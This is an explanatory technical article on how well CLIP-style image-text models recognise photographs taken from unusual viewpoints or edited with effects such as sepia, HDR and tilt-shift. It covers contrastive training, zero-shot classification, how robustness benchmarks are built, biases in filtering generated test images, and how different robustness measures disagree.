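# How well CLIP-style models recognise photographs taken from unusual viewpoints or edited with effects such as HDR, sepia and tilt-shift

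## How a CLIP-style model names what is in a photograph

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a neural network that learns from images paired with captions and can then name what a new photograph shows, without further training on the classes involved. OpenAI introduced it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). Other groups have since built similar models, including OpenCLIP, an open-source version, and Google DeepMind's SigLIP. A CLIP-style model is any model that has one encoder for images and one for text, and is trained to give matching images and captions similar vectors.

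The idea of learning from captions predates CLIP. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* credits Joulin and colleagues, who in 2016 trained a network to predict the words in the titles, descriptions and hashtags of a large photo collection, and Li and colleagues, who extended the method to short phrases a year later. CLIP made the approach work at a much larger scale. The usual benchmark in this field is ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes of object. According to OpenAI's *CLIP* repository, the model matched the original ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training examples.

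Those photographs mostly show things the way people like to photograph them. Cameras on cars and robots don't capture things that way, and Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2024) note in *Omniview-Tuning* that CLIP-style models are starting to be used with such cameras.

### Two encoders and one loss

An encoder turns its input into a list of numbers, or vector, called an embedding. The code of Towhee, a software library that adapts OpenAI's original, shows the steps. In the common "vision transformer" version, the image encoder cuts the picture into square patches. A picture 224 pixels on each side gives 49 patches of 32 pixels on each side. The encoder turns each patch into a vector, adds information about its position, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers in which the patches exchange information. It then produces a single vector for the whole picture. The text encoder works in much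 the same way on a caption of up to 77 tokens (words or pieces of words). A final step brings both vectors to the same length so that a program can compare them.

The model compares the two vectors using cosine similarity. It scales each vector to length 1, multiplies the two number by number, and adds up the products. The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

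Training adjusts both encoders to minimise a contrastive loss. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, the SigLIP paper, write the CLIP version for a batch of $N$ image-caption pairs as

$$
L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}}+\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{t\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right)
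$$

where $x_i$ is the embedding of image $i$, $y_i$ is the embedding of its caption (both scaled to length 1) and $t$ is a positive number that the model also learns. The left-hand fraction is the probability of picking the right caption for image $i$ out of all $N$ captions in the batch. The right-hand fraction is the probability of picking the right image for caption $i$. The loss falls as both approach 1.

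The loss therefore falls as an image's similarity to its own caption increases relative to its similarity to the other captions in the batch. Only these differences matter, so adding the same amount to every similarity leaves the loss unchanged. The number $t$ sets how sharply the loss reacts to small differences. Ruan and colleagues write the same loss with a "temperature" $\tau = 1/t$. In Towhee's code, $\tau$ starts at 0.07, so $t$ starts at about 14. In the models that OpenAI released, $t$ is 100.

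SigLIP replaces the contest within the batch with a yes-or-no question about every pair:

$$
L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\sigma\big(z_{ij}(t\,x_i\cdot y_j+b)\big)
$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1; $z_{ij}$ is 1 for a matching pair and −1 for any other; and $b$ is a learned offset. Zhai and colleagues start $b$ at −10 because non-matching pairs vastly outnumber matching ones and would otherwise dominate the first steps of training. In this version, the training loss does depend on absolute similarity. When the finished model classifies a picture, though, $t$ and $b$ are the same for every class, so it still chooses the most similar class.

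Neither loss contains a term for viewpoint or editing. If a mug appears in the training data once from the side and once from above, only the captions connect the two pictures. Training draws the two embeddings towards similar text if both captions say "mug", but if one says "top view", encoding the angle helps reduce the loss. A CLIP-style model may therefore learn from its data to be insensitive to viewpoint or editing, but the training objective does not guarantee it.

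### From similarities to a label

Zero-shot classification uses the trained encoders without further training. The user writes a prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a mug". The text encoder turns each prompt into an embedding, and the image encoder does the same for the photograph. The predicted class is the one whose prompt embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image embedding. Multiplying each similarity by $t$, exponentiating, and dividing by the sum over all classes (the "softmax") gives a probability for each class.

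In this example, the model compares a photograph of a mug with three prompts, one each for a mug, a bowl and a lamp. The similarities below are invented, and $t$ is 100.

| Photograph | Mug | Bowl | Lamp | Probabilities | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the side | 0.270 | 0.255 | 0.230 | 81%, 18%, 1% | Mug |
| From slightly above | 0.260 | 0.255 | 0.230 | 60%, 37%, 3% | Mug |
| From higher up | 0.250 | 0.255 | 0.230 | 36%, 59%, 5% | Bowl |
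| From the side, with an edit that lowers everything | 0.220 | 0.205 | 0.180 | 81%, 18%, 1% | Mug |
| From the side, with an edit that makes the mug look bowl-like | 0.262 | 0.264 | 0.230 | 44%, 54%, 2% | Bowl |

The label depends on the margin, which is the similarity of the right class minus that of its closest rival. The model's answer changes from mug to bowl once the mug's similarity drops below the bowl's, which is 0.255. In the fourth row, the mug's similarity falls by 0.050, but the label stays correct because its rivals' similarities fall as much. In the last row, it falls by only 0.008, but the label is wrong because the bowl's similarity has risen.

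The multiplier does not affect which class scores highest. With $t$ at about 14, the first row would give 42%, 34% and 24%, and the answer would still be "mug".

Real margins can be about this small. In OpenAI's sample run with the prompts "a diagram", "a dog" and "a cat", the diagram gets 99.3% and the dog 0.4%, which works out to a lead of about 0.055 in similarity score. In another sample run, with 100 classes, "snake" gets 65% and "turtle" 12%, a similarity lead of less than 0.02.

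Test results depend on the list of classes. A change of angle that leaves "mug" well ahead of "lamp" may push it behind "bowl", so a benchmark with many similar classes will look harder than one without them. Accuracy also measures only whether the margin is above or below zero. A sepia filter could halve every margin without making any correct answer wrong, and the damage would show up only when something else in the same picture reduced the margin further.

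### What happens to the picture first

The image encoder receives a processed copy of the photograph. Towhee's code resizes the picture so that its shorter side is 224 pixels, crops it to the central square, converts it to red-green-blue colour and normalises the pixel values. Bumblebee, a separate machine-learning library, has the same resizing and cropping defaults. These steps partly remove some photographic effects and leave others unchanged.

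Resizing mostly affects fine detail. A photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels shrinks by a factor of about 13, so a blur 13 pixels wide becomes about one pixel wide. Much of the fine grain from a sensitive sensor also averages out. A blur 200 pixels wide is still 15 pixels wide afterwards.

The crop removes an eighth of the width from each side of a 4:3 landscape photograph, and these edges are where a fisheye lens bends the image most. Tilt-shift pictures usually have a sharp horizontal band with blur above and below it. The crop keeps the full height of both blurred areas in a landscape picture, but it removes the top and bottom strips of a portrait picture, where the blur tends to be strongest.

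Some models don't crop the picture. OpenCLIP's *image preprocessing* documentation lists a "squash" mode, used by SigLIP models, that forces the whole frame into a square. This keeps the edges but makes everything in a 4:3 landscape picture a quarter narrower, which is a mild geometric distortion. A third option pads the picture with blank strips.

Normalising subtracts a fixed number from each colour channel and divides by another. Each model uses the same numbers for every photograph, so normalising does not adapt to the picture as a camera's automatic white balance does. A sepia picture stays brown, and an underexposed one stays dark. According to OpenCLIP, using the wrong numbers for a model will significantly degrade its performance. A test that made this mistake could therefore show a drop in accuracy that the photographs did not cause.

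### Viewpoint, capture settings and edits

Photographs of the same object can differ in three ways. A viewpoint shift moves or turns the camera relative to the object. A capture setting is a choice fixed when the picture is taken, such as aperture, shutter speed, ISO (the sensor's sensitivity to light) or lens. A post-processing edit alters the picture afterwards.

*Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) separates "acquisition parameters", which include exposure, aperture, ISO and focal length, from "processing parameters", which include JPEG compression, sharpening and resizing. Researchers can apply an edit to any existing image collection and compare each picture with its original, but they can't change the aperture of a photograph already taken, so tests of capture settings need new photographs or surviving camera records. *Measurement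 Plasticity* (2025) also separates capture from editing. It uses 27 physical combinations of ISO, aperture and shutter speed for each sample, and keeps digital changes of hue, saturation and brightness as a separate condition.

Brightening a picture with the camera's capture settings also has side effects that a brightness slider lacks. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) notes that a higher ISO may add noise, a slower shutter blurs whatever moves, and a wider aperture leaves less of the scene in focus.

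The best-known effects fall into place as follows, some more neatly than others.

| Effect | Where it arises | What it does to the picture | Mixed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird's-eye view | Viewpoint | Shows the top of the object and hides its sides | The object is often smaller as well |
| Fisheye | Capture (lens) | Bends straight lines, most of all near the edges | Software can add the same bend later |
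| Long exposure | Capture (shutter) | Smears moving things or makes them vanish | Blending many short exposures looks similar |
| HDR (high dynamic range) | Capture and edit | Keeps detail in both shadows and highlights | Many "HDR" pictures are single photographs with an HDR-look filter |
| Sepia | Edit | Replaces colours with shades of brown | A camera's sepia mode does this before saving |
| Tilt-shift | Capture (special lens) or edit (added blur) | Leaves a sharp band between blurred areas, so that scenes look like miniatures | Photographers usually shoot the miniature look from above |

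HDR and tilt-shift can each involve both capture and editing. A classic HDR picture merges several exposures, which is part of capture, and then compresses the wide range of brightness to fit what a screen can show, which is an edit called tone mapping. A tilt-shift picture from the web may combine a high viewpoint, a special lens and added blur, so if a model labels it wrongly, we can't tell from the label which of these caused the error.

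*Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) compared 84 zero-shot CLIP models with 127 ImageNet models trained without captions. It judged each model by its accuracy on a given kind of picture relative to its overall accuracy, a form of effective robustness. By this measure, the CLIP models did better than the ImageNet models on pictures with unusual colour or texture, and worse on pictures with an unusual pose or only part of the object in view. A single overall robustness score would have hidden this difference, which suggests that the kinds of change should be treated separately. The pictures were ordinary ImageNet photographs labelled for such factors, so other differences may have contributed to the result.

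### Distribution shift and its neighbours

All these changes are examples of distribution shift, a systematic difference between the test images and the images used for training or for the reference test. For CLIP-style models, comparing the test images with the reference test is more useful, because the training images come from the web, which has plenty of sepia portraits and aerial photographs. An "unusual" picture may therefore be rare in the training data but not new.

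Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, call a shift natural if the test images are unmodified and synthetic if someone altered existing images to make the test. By this definition, a real bird's-eye photograph is natural and a sepia filter applied to ImageNet is synthetic. They tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and found that robustness to synthetic shifts often carried over little or not at all to natural ones. The study predates CLIP, but it is a good reason not to treat a strong result on filters as evidence that a model can handle unusual camera angles.

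Viewpoint changes and photo effects differ from two other well-studied kinds of change, adversarial perturbations and artistic renditions. An adversarial perturbation is a pattern of tiny pixel changes that an attacker computes to make a particular model fail. In one set of attacks, Taori and colleagues let no pixel value change by more than 2/255 of the brightness range. A sepia filter, by contrast, is easy to see and isn't designed to fool a model. The distinction is not strict, because some researchers search for the camera positions at which a classifier does worst. Paintings and sketches replace the photograph with someone's depiction of the object, so they change much more than how it was photographed. Ruan and colleagues count such renditions among "2D" shifts and report that CLIP does clearly worse on their 3D viewpoint benchmarks.

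The hardest part of any such test is changing one thing at a time. *Dataset Interfaces* (Vendrow, Jain and colleagues, 2023) reports that an ImageNet classifier got only 2% of AI-generated photos of plates in the grass right, largely because the plates were almost all empty, while ImageNet's plates usually hold food. When the researchers generated plates that matched ImageNet's, grass lowered accuracy only from 90% to 75%, whereas empty plates without grass lowered it to 6%.

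Photographs from above can lead to the same mistake, since they probably differ from eye-level ones in background and object size as well as in angle. A test of a CLIP-style model should therefore keep the object, its surroundings and the prompts the same, change only how the photograph is taken, and check whether the right label still scores highest.

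## How the tests are built and scored

To get the pictures for such a test, researchers can take or collect photographs, filter existing pictures, render 3D models, or generate images from text. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) rates these four sources by whether the images look realistic, whether the method extends easily to many classes and changes, and whether the strength of the change is adjustable. These ratings fill the middle three columns of the table below.

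| Source of images | Realistic | Easy to extend | Adjustable strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Yes | No | No | Other things change along with the shot |
| Filters | No | Yes | Yes | The change must be computable from the picture |
| 3D models | Yes | No | Yes | Every class needs a 3D model |
| Text prompts | Yes | Yes | No | The generator may change more than the prompt asks for |

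### Photographs, filters and 3D models

The most direct method is to stage the photographs. Researchers gather several objects of each class, photograph each one in a standard way, change one thing, such as the camera's position or aperture, and photograph it again. For ObjectNet, people staged photographs of household objects from varied viewpoints and against varied backgrounds. Vendrow and colleagues point out that staging gives strong control over what a picture contains, but it is slow and expensive, and may be impossible for an object such as a polar bear.

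An easier way to build a test is to search for existing photographs, either by typing "a photo of a dog on a beach" into a search engine or by searching LAION-5B, a huge collection of captioned web images. Vendrow and colleagues checked how well this works for five changes: night, snow, beach, blue objects and sketches. They showed crowd workers grids of 48 pictures and asked which ones contained the right object and which showed the requested change. Pictures from the Bing search engine showed the change less often than AI-generated ones did. Pictures from LAION-5B showed it about as often as the AI-generated ones but more often lacked the object. Collected photographs also have no unchanged counterparts, so the test can't compare a model's results on the same picture with and without the change.

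Even carefully labelled photographs differ in more than the labelled factor. OOD-CV is a set of real photographs of ten kinds of object, sorted by factors such as weather. Dünkel and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on OOD-CV's training pictures, then tested it on the set's snow, rain and fog photographs and on generated images of the same weather. The model was less accurate on the real photographs. They suspect the real photographs also differ in image quality, size and noise. The generated weather may also have been milder, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

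A third option is to label photographs that already exist. For ImageNet-X, Idrissi and colleagues labelled the ImageNet validation photographs for 16 factors, including pose, background, colour and partial view. This needs no new pictures, but it compares different subjects, such as one dog in a usual pose and another dog in an unusual one.

Filters avoid that problem. A program takes an existing photograph and computes a changed version, so every changed picture has an exact original with the same label. The best-known set of this kind, ImageNet-C, applies 15 changes to ImageNet photographs at five strengths each:

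- three kinds of noise;
- blur from defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom;
- snow, frost, fog and brightness;
- contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression.

The usual objection to filters is that the results look artificial. This is fair for simple fog filters, because real fog thickens with distance and these filters have no information about distance. A newer set, 3D Common Corruptions (3DCC), uses the geometry of the scene, so its fog thickens with distance and its blur can vary with distance too. The objection applies much less to sepia, because a test can compute the effect from the original pixels just as an editing program would. It applies partly to simulated tilt-shift blur, which reproduces what editing software does but only approximates a special lens. No filter can produce a truly new viewpoint, because the original picture doesn't show the far side of the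 object.

*On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeepBench, a tool that uses GPT-4o to choose which filters to test. GPT-4o receives a description of the intended use and a fixed list of filters, then picks those likely to matter. The researchers repeated this ten times for each of six uses, including driving, satellite imagery and food photography, and kept the filters chosen in a majority of runs. Brightness, contrast and rotation were chosen for nearly every use, and simulated clouds for satellite pictures. CLIP was the most robust model on average, and ALIGN, a similar model from Google, was the least. SigLIP did well in some fields but was less stable. Because the filters differ between fields, a lower score for satellite pictures than for food doesn't show that satellite pictures are harder in general.

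Rendering gives the most precise control over viewpoint. The researcher places a 3D model of an object in a virtual scene, sets the camera's position numerically, and renders one picture per position, keeping the object, light and background the same. ImageNet-V, a set of difficult viewpoints, was made this way. Vendrow and colleagues object that rendered pictures often don't look like photographs, whereas Dünkel and colleagues consider them realistic. How realistic they look depends on the renderer and the 3D models. Both groups say that finding a 3D model for every class takes a lot of work, and Dünkel and colleagues add that weather such as snow is very hard to render.

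### Images generated from text

A text-to-image model such as Stable Diffusion starts with random noise and removes it step by step, guided by a prompt, until a picture emerges. A researcher could simply ask for "a photo of a plate" and "a photo of a plate in the grass" and compare the results. As the empty plates in *Dataset Interfaces* showed, the generator's typical plate may not be ImageNet's typical plate. Vendrow and colleagues therefore build their test in four steps:

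1. They teach Stable Diffusion a new "word" for each ImageNet class. This procedure, textual inversion, leaves the generator unchanged and adjusts only the vector that stands for the word, until prompts containing it fit the class's real photographs.
2. They put the word into prompts that describe a change, such as "a photo of a [word] at night", and generate many images.
3. They use CLIP to compare each image with two captions, one naming the class and one naming the change. They discard any image whose similarity to either caption is too low.
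4. They subtract a classifier's accuracy on the remaining images from its accuracy on images of the same classes made with the plain prompt "a photo of a [word]".

For the class caption in step 3, Vendrow and colleagues set the threshold at the 20th percentile of the similarity scores between the caption and all real validation photographs of that class. For the caption describing the change, they looked at sample images and chose the lowest percentile at which every sample showed the change. The share of images that passed both checks was 89.9% for bright sunlight, 61.1% for night, and 29.9% for images that also had to contain a person. They excluded classes with fewer than five remaining images, so the results for harder changes are based on fewer classes.

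The finished benchmark covers 23 changes. Nine are backgrounds or weather, five are colours of the object, four are kinds of light (bright sunlight, dusk, night and studio lighting), three are art styles, and two add a person or a flower. The lighting changes are the closest to photographic effects. None of the 23 alters the viewpoint or the lens, or applies HDR, sepia or tilt-shift.

A prompt either mentions snow or doesn't, and adding the word can rearrange the whole picture. CNS-Bench was designed to solve both problems. Dünkel and colleagues train a small set of weight adjustments, known as a LoRA adapter, for each combination of class and change. The adapter learns the difference between "a picture of a dog" and "a picture of a dog in heavy snow". The generator then runs with the weights

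$$
\theta^* = \theta + s\,\theta_{\text{LoRA}}
$$

where $\theta$ stands for its original weights and $s$ sets the strength of the change. At $s=0$ there is no added snow, and at $s=2.5$ there is a lot. The adapter switches on only for the last 75% of the noise-removal steps, after the rough layout is in place, so the dog stays roughly where it was.

CNS-Bench required 1,400 adapters, one for each pairing of 100 classes with 14 changes, and about 2,000 hours of computing on graphics processors. Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 classifiers on the resulting 192,168 images, which show the changes at six strengths, including zero. Eight of the changes are styles, such as cartoon, graffiti and tattoo, and six are weather, smog or dust, so CNS-Bench provides no direct evidence on camera angles or photo effects. Its method would suit them, though, because sepia, defocus and height above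 the ground all vary by degree.

Adjustable strength also makes it possible to measure the failure point, the smallest $s$ at which a model gets a particular image wrong, which a yes-or-no test can't do. Failures build up gradually with snow, but with the cartoon style most occur at around $s=1.5$, possibly because the models begin to answer "comic book", which is an ImageNet class.

### When a model helps to choose its own test

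Generated images need filtering because generators sometimes draw the wrong object, but using CLIP to filter a test meant for CLIP is circular. The filter keeps an image when its embedding is close enough to that of a caption naming the right class. Zero-shot classification relies on the same similarity, but compares it across classes instead of against a fixed threshold. If sepia toning stopped CLIP from recognising a mug, the filter would tend to discard the image as a generation error, and CLIP's accuracy on the remaining images would still look high.

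Dünkel and colleagues measured how much this kind of filter discards. They labelled a set of generated images by hand and compared two filters:

| Filter | Bad images removed | Good images wrongly removed |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP and captions only | 90% | 36% |
| Four checks combined | 88% | 12% |

Many of the good images that the CLIP-only filter removed were hard to classify, so the filter made a ResNet-50's accuracy drop look smaller than it was on the hand-labelled images. The bias would probably be larger for CLIP itself, because the ResNet-50 had no part in the filtering.

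The combined filter compares each image with two captions and with its own unchanged version, and discards any image that fails at least two of the four checks. Dünkel and colleagues used no ImageNet-trained models in the filter because they wanted to test ImageNet classifiers. By the same reasoning, a filter for testing CLIP should not use CLIP, but three of the four checks use CLIP embeddings (the other uses DINOv2, a model trained on images alone). The scores that CNS-Bench reports for CLIP models may therefore be somewhat too high.

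The generated images in *Dataset Interfaces* may be an easier test for CLIP than photographs of the same things would be. CLIP's class threshold is set so that about 80% of real ImageNet photographs would pass, but 92.6% of the images generated with the plain prompt passed. The generated images may pass more often because Stable Diffusion processes its prompts with a CLIP-style text encoder.

The opposite bias arises when researchers keep only the images that models get wrong. ImageNet-D, a set of generated pictures with unusual backgrounds, textures and materials, uses several reference models in this way to make the test difficult. If images enter the set only when a particular reference model fails on them, that model will score near zero on the test, however good it is in general. Other models will also do badly if they have similar weaknesses, and will look strong if they don't.

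Tu and colleagues show how much the choice of wrong answers can affect scores. They gave models four possible answers for each ImageNet-D picture, three of them wrong answers taken from a model's most confident mistakes. When a ResNet-50 supplied the wrong answers, a large CLIP model got 92% right on the material pictures and 95% on the texture pictures. When the same CLIP model supplied its own, it got 14% and 13% on the same pictures, which is worse than guessing. If the wrong answers are the ones a model itself rates highest, it has to rate the right answer above all of them, so the four-way choice is about as hard for it as the full list of classes. SigLIP got 67% and 65% with the wrong answers CLIP had supplied, and 61% on both sets with its own, so the selection of wrong answers doesn't fully explain the gap between the two models.

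Real photographs can have the same bias. Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-A, a common test set, from photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) reports that a standard ResNet-50 classifies 0.8% of the set correctly, while a CLIP model with a similar image encoder classifies 22.8% correctly. Much of that gap may come from how the photographs were chosen.

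Generated images raise another difficulty because CLIP's embeddings seem to reflect whether an image is generated. In *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space*, Asperti (2026) computed CLIP embeddings for a mixture of human-made and AI-generated paintings and found the two directions along which the embeddings varied most. The two kinds of painting separated substantially along these directions, though nobody had trained the model to tell them apart. The separation appeared with different generators, collections and versions of CLIP, and it remained after conversion to greyscale, cropping and heavy shrinking. Asperti could also move an image's embedding far along the main direction with barely visible edits that changed no pixel by more than about 5% of the brightness range.

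These were paintings, so they are evidence about photographs only by analogy. If photographs behave the same way, a test that compares real photographs with generated sepia ones measures two changes at once, sepia and being generated. *Dataset Interfaces* and CNS-Bench avoid this by generating both images, though sepia could still affect generated images differently from real ones. The separation also doesn't prove that labelling becomes less accurate, because whether a label is correct depends only on whether the right class scores higher than its closest rival.

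### Five measures and how they disagree

Once the images exist, the same set of answers can yield very different verdicts. Let $A_{\text{ref}}$ be a model's accuracy on the reference images and $A_{\text{shift}}$ its accuracy on the changed ones. The simplest measure of robustness is $A_{\text{shift}}$ itself. The accuracy drop is

$$
D = A_{\text{ref}} - A_{\text{shift}}
$$

and the relative drop is the share of the original accuracy that the model loses:

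$$
R = \frac{A_{\text{ref}} - A_{\text{shift}}}{A_{\text{ref}}}
$$

Prediction consistency needs a paired test but no labels. For $n$ pairs, with $x_i$ the original picture, $x_i'$ the changed one and $f$ the model's answer, it is

$$
C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[f(x_i') = f(x_i)\big]
$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they don't. Koddenbrock and colleagues use the opposite quantity, $1-C$, which they call the label flip probability. It is useful where nobody has labelled the pictures, but a model that calls a mug a bowl both before and after the edit counts as perfectly consistent.

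Consistency also measures changes in the answers that the accuracy drop can miss, because the drop is the share of answers that go from right to wrong minus the share that go from wrong to right. If an edit turns 10% of the answers from right to wrong and another 10% from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same even though a fifth of the answers have changed.

Effective robustness, which comes from Taori and colleagues, asks whether a model does better on changed images than its ordinary accuracy would lead one to expect:

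$$
\rho = A_{\text{shift}} - \beta(A_{\text{ref}})
$$

To find $\beta$, researchers plot $A_{\text{shift}}$ against $A_{\text{ref}}$ for many baseline models and fit a trend line. A model above the line has positive effective robustness. Tu and colleagues fit a straight line after rescaling both axes with a probit transformation, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The measure depends on which baseline models go into the fit, and it is unreliable for a model if few baselines have a reference accuracy close to its own.

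Suppose two models are tested on paired pictures, with and without a photo filter (all numbers here are invented). The filter lowers model A's accuracy from 90% to 78% and model B's from 70% to 60%. It changes 14% of A's answers from right to wrong, 2% from wrong to right, and 3% from one wrong answer to another. For B, these shares are 15%, 5% and 10%. The trend line predicts 80% accuracy on filtered pictures for a model like A and 55% for a model like B.

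| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on filtered pictures | 78% | 60% | A |
| Accuracy drop | 12 points | 10 points | B |
| Relative drop | 13.3% | 14.3% | A |
| Prediction consistency | 81% | 70% | A |
| Effective robustness | −2 points | +5 points | B |

These verdicts are all valid. A is the better choice for sorting filtered photographs because it gets more of them right. Someone studying whether B's training method protects against filters would cite B's effective robustness. A claim that one model is "more robust" therefore means little unless it names the measure used.

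The same thing happens with real models. CNS-Bench compares a CLIP model with ConvNeXt-B, a modern classifier trained on ImageNet labels. Averaged over all 14 changes, their accuracy at each strength is:

| Strength of the change | CLIP (ViT-B/16) | ConvNeXt-B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87% | 93% |
| 1.0 | 88% | 92% |
| 1.5 | 87% | 89% |
| 2.0 | 86% | 85% |
| 2.5 | 81% | 79% |

ConvNeXt-B has the higher average accuracy, but CLIP loses less accuracy and is more accurate at the two strongest settings. Dünkel and colleagues report a "relative corruption error", which divides a model's increase in errors by that of AlexNet, an early neural network, and averages the result over the changes. Lower is better, and CLIP scores 0.23 against 0.69 for ConvNeXt-B. On the plain corruption error, which doesn't subtract the errors a model makes on unchanged images, ConvNeXt-B does better, with 0.36 against 0.42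 for CLIP. CLIP was used in filtering the images, which may have helped it here, so the figures are better evidence that the choice of measure matters than that either model is more robust.

Vendrow and colleagues also measure each type of change by plotting many classifiers' accuracy on changed images against their accuracy on plain ones and taking the slope of the trend. A steep slope means that generally better classifiers also do better on changed images. "In the water" and "studio lighting" reduced accuracy by about the same amount on average, but the slope was lower for studio lighting, so better classifiers gained less on those images. The slope was also lower for changes of light in general than for changes of background. If the same holds for other photographic changes, higher scores on ordinary benchmarks won't be enough to make classifiers handle them well.

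### Is CLIP more robust than supervised models?

Studies appear to disagree about how robust CLIP is. OpenAI's *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* presents it as far more robust than standard ImageNet models. A 2023 study by Tu, Deng and Gedeon, *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)*, largely agrees for individual visual factors, with the notable exception of pose. Wang and colleagues conclude that CLIP is significantly less robust than its supervised counterparts, except on natural shifts.

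Tu and colleagues began with 51 zero-shot CLIP models and later extended the study to 84. For each factor, their trend line relates accuracy on the photographs with that label to accuracy on all of ImageNet-X. CLIP models lie above the trend for colour, texture, shape, subcategory, and objects that are larger or smaller than usual. They resemble the other models on background. CLIP models trained on LAION data do better on shape than those trained on OpenAI's own data, but worse on pose and background.

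Wang and colleagues compare CLIP models directly with ImageNet models that have the same type of image encoder. Their benchmark contains seven natural shifts, three synthetic ones and 11 kinds of attack. The synthetic ones are ImageNet-C, ImageNet-P (which makes small changes such as slight rotations and brightness steps) and Stylized ImageNet, which replaces the texture of each picture with that of a painting. Some of their results on real photographs are:

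| Image encoder | Training | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Drop | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Supervised | 76.1% | 62.7% | 13.4 points | 35.8% |
| ResNet-50 | CLIP | 59.9% | 52.6% | 7.2 points | 39.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | Supervised | 84.2% | 74.1% | 10.1 points | 51.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | CLIP | 66.9% | 62.5% | 4.4 points | 53.5% |

ImageNetV2 is a new set of photographs collected in the same way as the original ImageNet. CLIP gets fewer of them right than the supervised model, but its accuracy drops only about half as much from the original set to the new one.

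Wang and colleagues' figures show the CLIP models falling behind in plain accuracy on several natural shifts, not only on ImageNetV2 as they write. The supervised ViT-B/16 is slightly ahead on ImageNet-A and on two sets of video frames, and the supervised ViT-B/32 is ahead on these and, very slightly, on ObjectNet. CLIP's clear lead over the ResNets is therefore partly due to the ResNets being weaker than the supervised ViTs.

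Averaged over synthetic changes and attacks, CLIP's result is 11.8% lower than that of its supervised counterpart. The claim that CLIP is less robust is based on this figure, but the CLIP models are already 14 to 17 points behind on unmodified ImageNet pictures. The average also includes attacks on another dataset, so one can't simply subtract one gap from the other. Still, a model that starts that far behind will usually finish behind, even if the changes lower its accuracy no more than the other model's. Wang and colleagues describe the effective robustness of the two groups as comparable on these tests. CLIP does worse on "relative robustness", by which they mean accuracy on the changed images compared with that of the supervised counterpart.

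The two studies differ in three respects. Tu and colleagues judge each CLIP model against a trend that accounts for its overall accuracy, whereas Wang and colleagues base their negative verdict mainly on plain accuracy. Tu and colleagues use ordinary photographs that vary in pose or colour, whereas the negative verdict concerns noise, artificial texture and attacks. The trend comes from a large, mixed group of models, whereas Wang and colleagues compare CLIP directly with four supervised models that have matching encoders. Both conclusions can be true, because CLIP can lose less accuracy than expected on unusual photographs and still classify fewer noisy pictures correctly than a supervised model.

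None of the measures removes the advantage that supervised models have on the reference test from learning on ImageNet's training photographs. Part of their drop on any other set is the loss of that advantage. A zero-shot CLIP model never had it, so its smaller drop may overstate how well it copes with the change itself. Paired tests reduce this problem but don't eliminate it, because the unedited photographs still favour the supervised model. To judge how an effect such as sepia influences CLIP, it is safer to compare CLIP's results before and after the edit.

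### What the standard test sets contain

Developers of CLIP-style models often report accuracy on ImageNet and a familiar group of shifted test sets. In their extended study, Tu and colleagues average accuracy across ImageNet and six of these sets, and separately across six of the 3DCC changes at full strength: near focus, far focus, flash, two kinds of motion blur and fog. All but fog imitate something a camera does. The models below all use the ViT-L/14 image encoder but differ in their training data.

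| Training data | ImageNet and six shifted sets | Six 3DCC changes at full strength |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 68% | 38% |
| LAION-2B | 72% | 42% |
| MetaCLIP-400M | 76% | 45% |
| DFN-2B | 78% | 50% |

MetaCLIP-400M and DFN-2B are more carefully selected collections of web images. In a separate comparison of training methods, a large SigLIP model scores 75% on ordinary classification and 46% on 3DCC, which uses pictures with strong camera-like damage. ViTamin, a newer image encoder design, scores 79% and 53%, so even the best of these models fails on nearly half of the damaged pictures. All these models date from before 2025, and current encoders may score higher.

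A higher average from a newer encoder would say little about camera angles or editing unless the sets behind it contained such changes. Many of them don't:

| Test set | What changes | Photographic changes |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs, collected in the original way | None on purpose |
| ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch | Art, toys and drawings instead of photographs | None on purpose |
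| ImageNet-A | Photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong | None on purpose |
| ImageNet-Vid, YouTube-BB | Frames from videos | Some motion blur, by chance |
| ObjectNet | Staged household objects | Viewpoint, mixed with background |
| ImageNet-X | Labels for existing photographs | Partial view and colour, but not as edits |
| ImageNet-C | 15 filters | Noise, blur, brightness, contrast, JPEG compression |
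| ImageNet-P | 10 small changes | Noise, blur, brightness, slight rotation and tilt |
| 3DCC, as Tu and colleagues use it | Six changes based on scene geometry | Focus, flash, motion blur |
| *Dataset Interfaces* | 23 generated changes | Four kinds of light |
| CNS-Bench | 14 generated changes | None |

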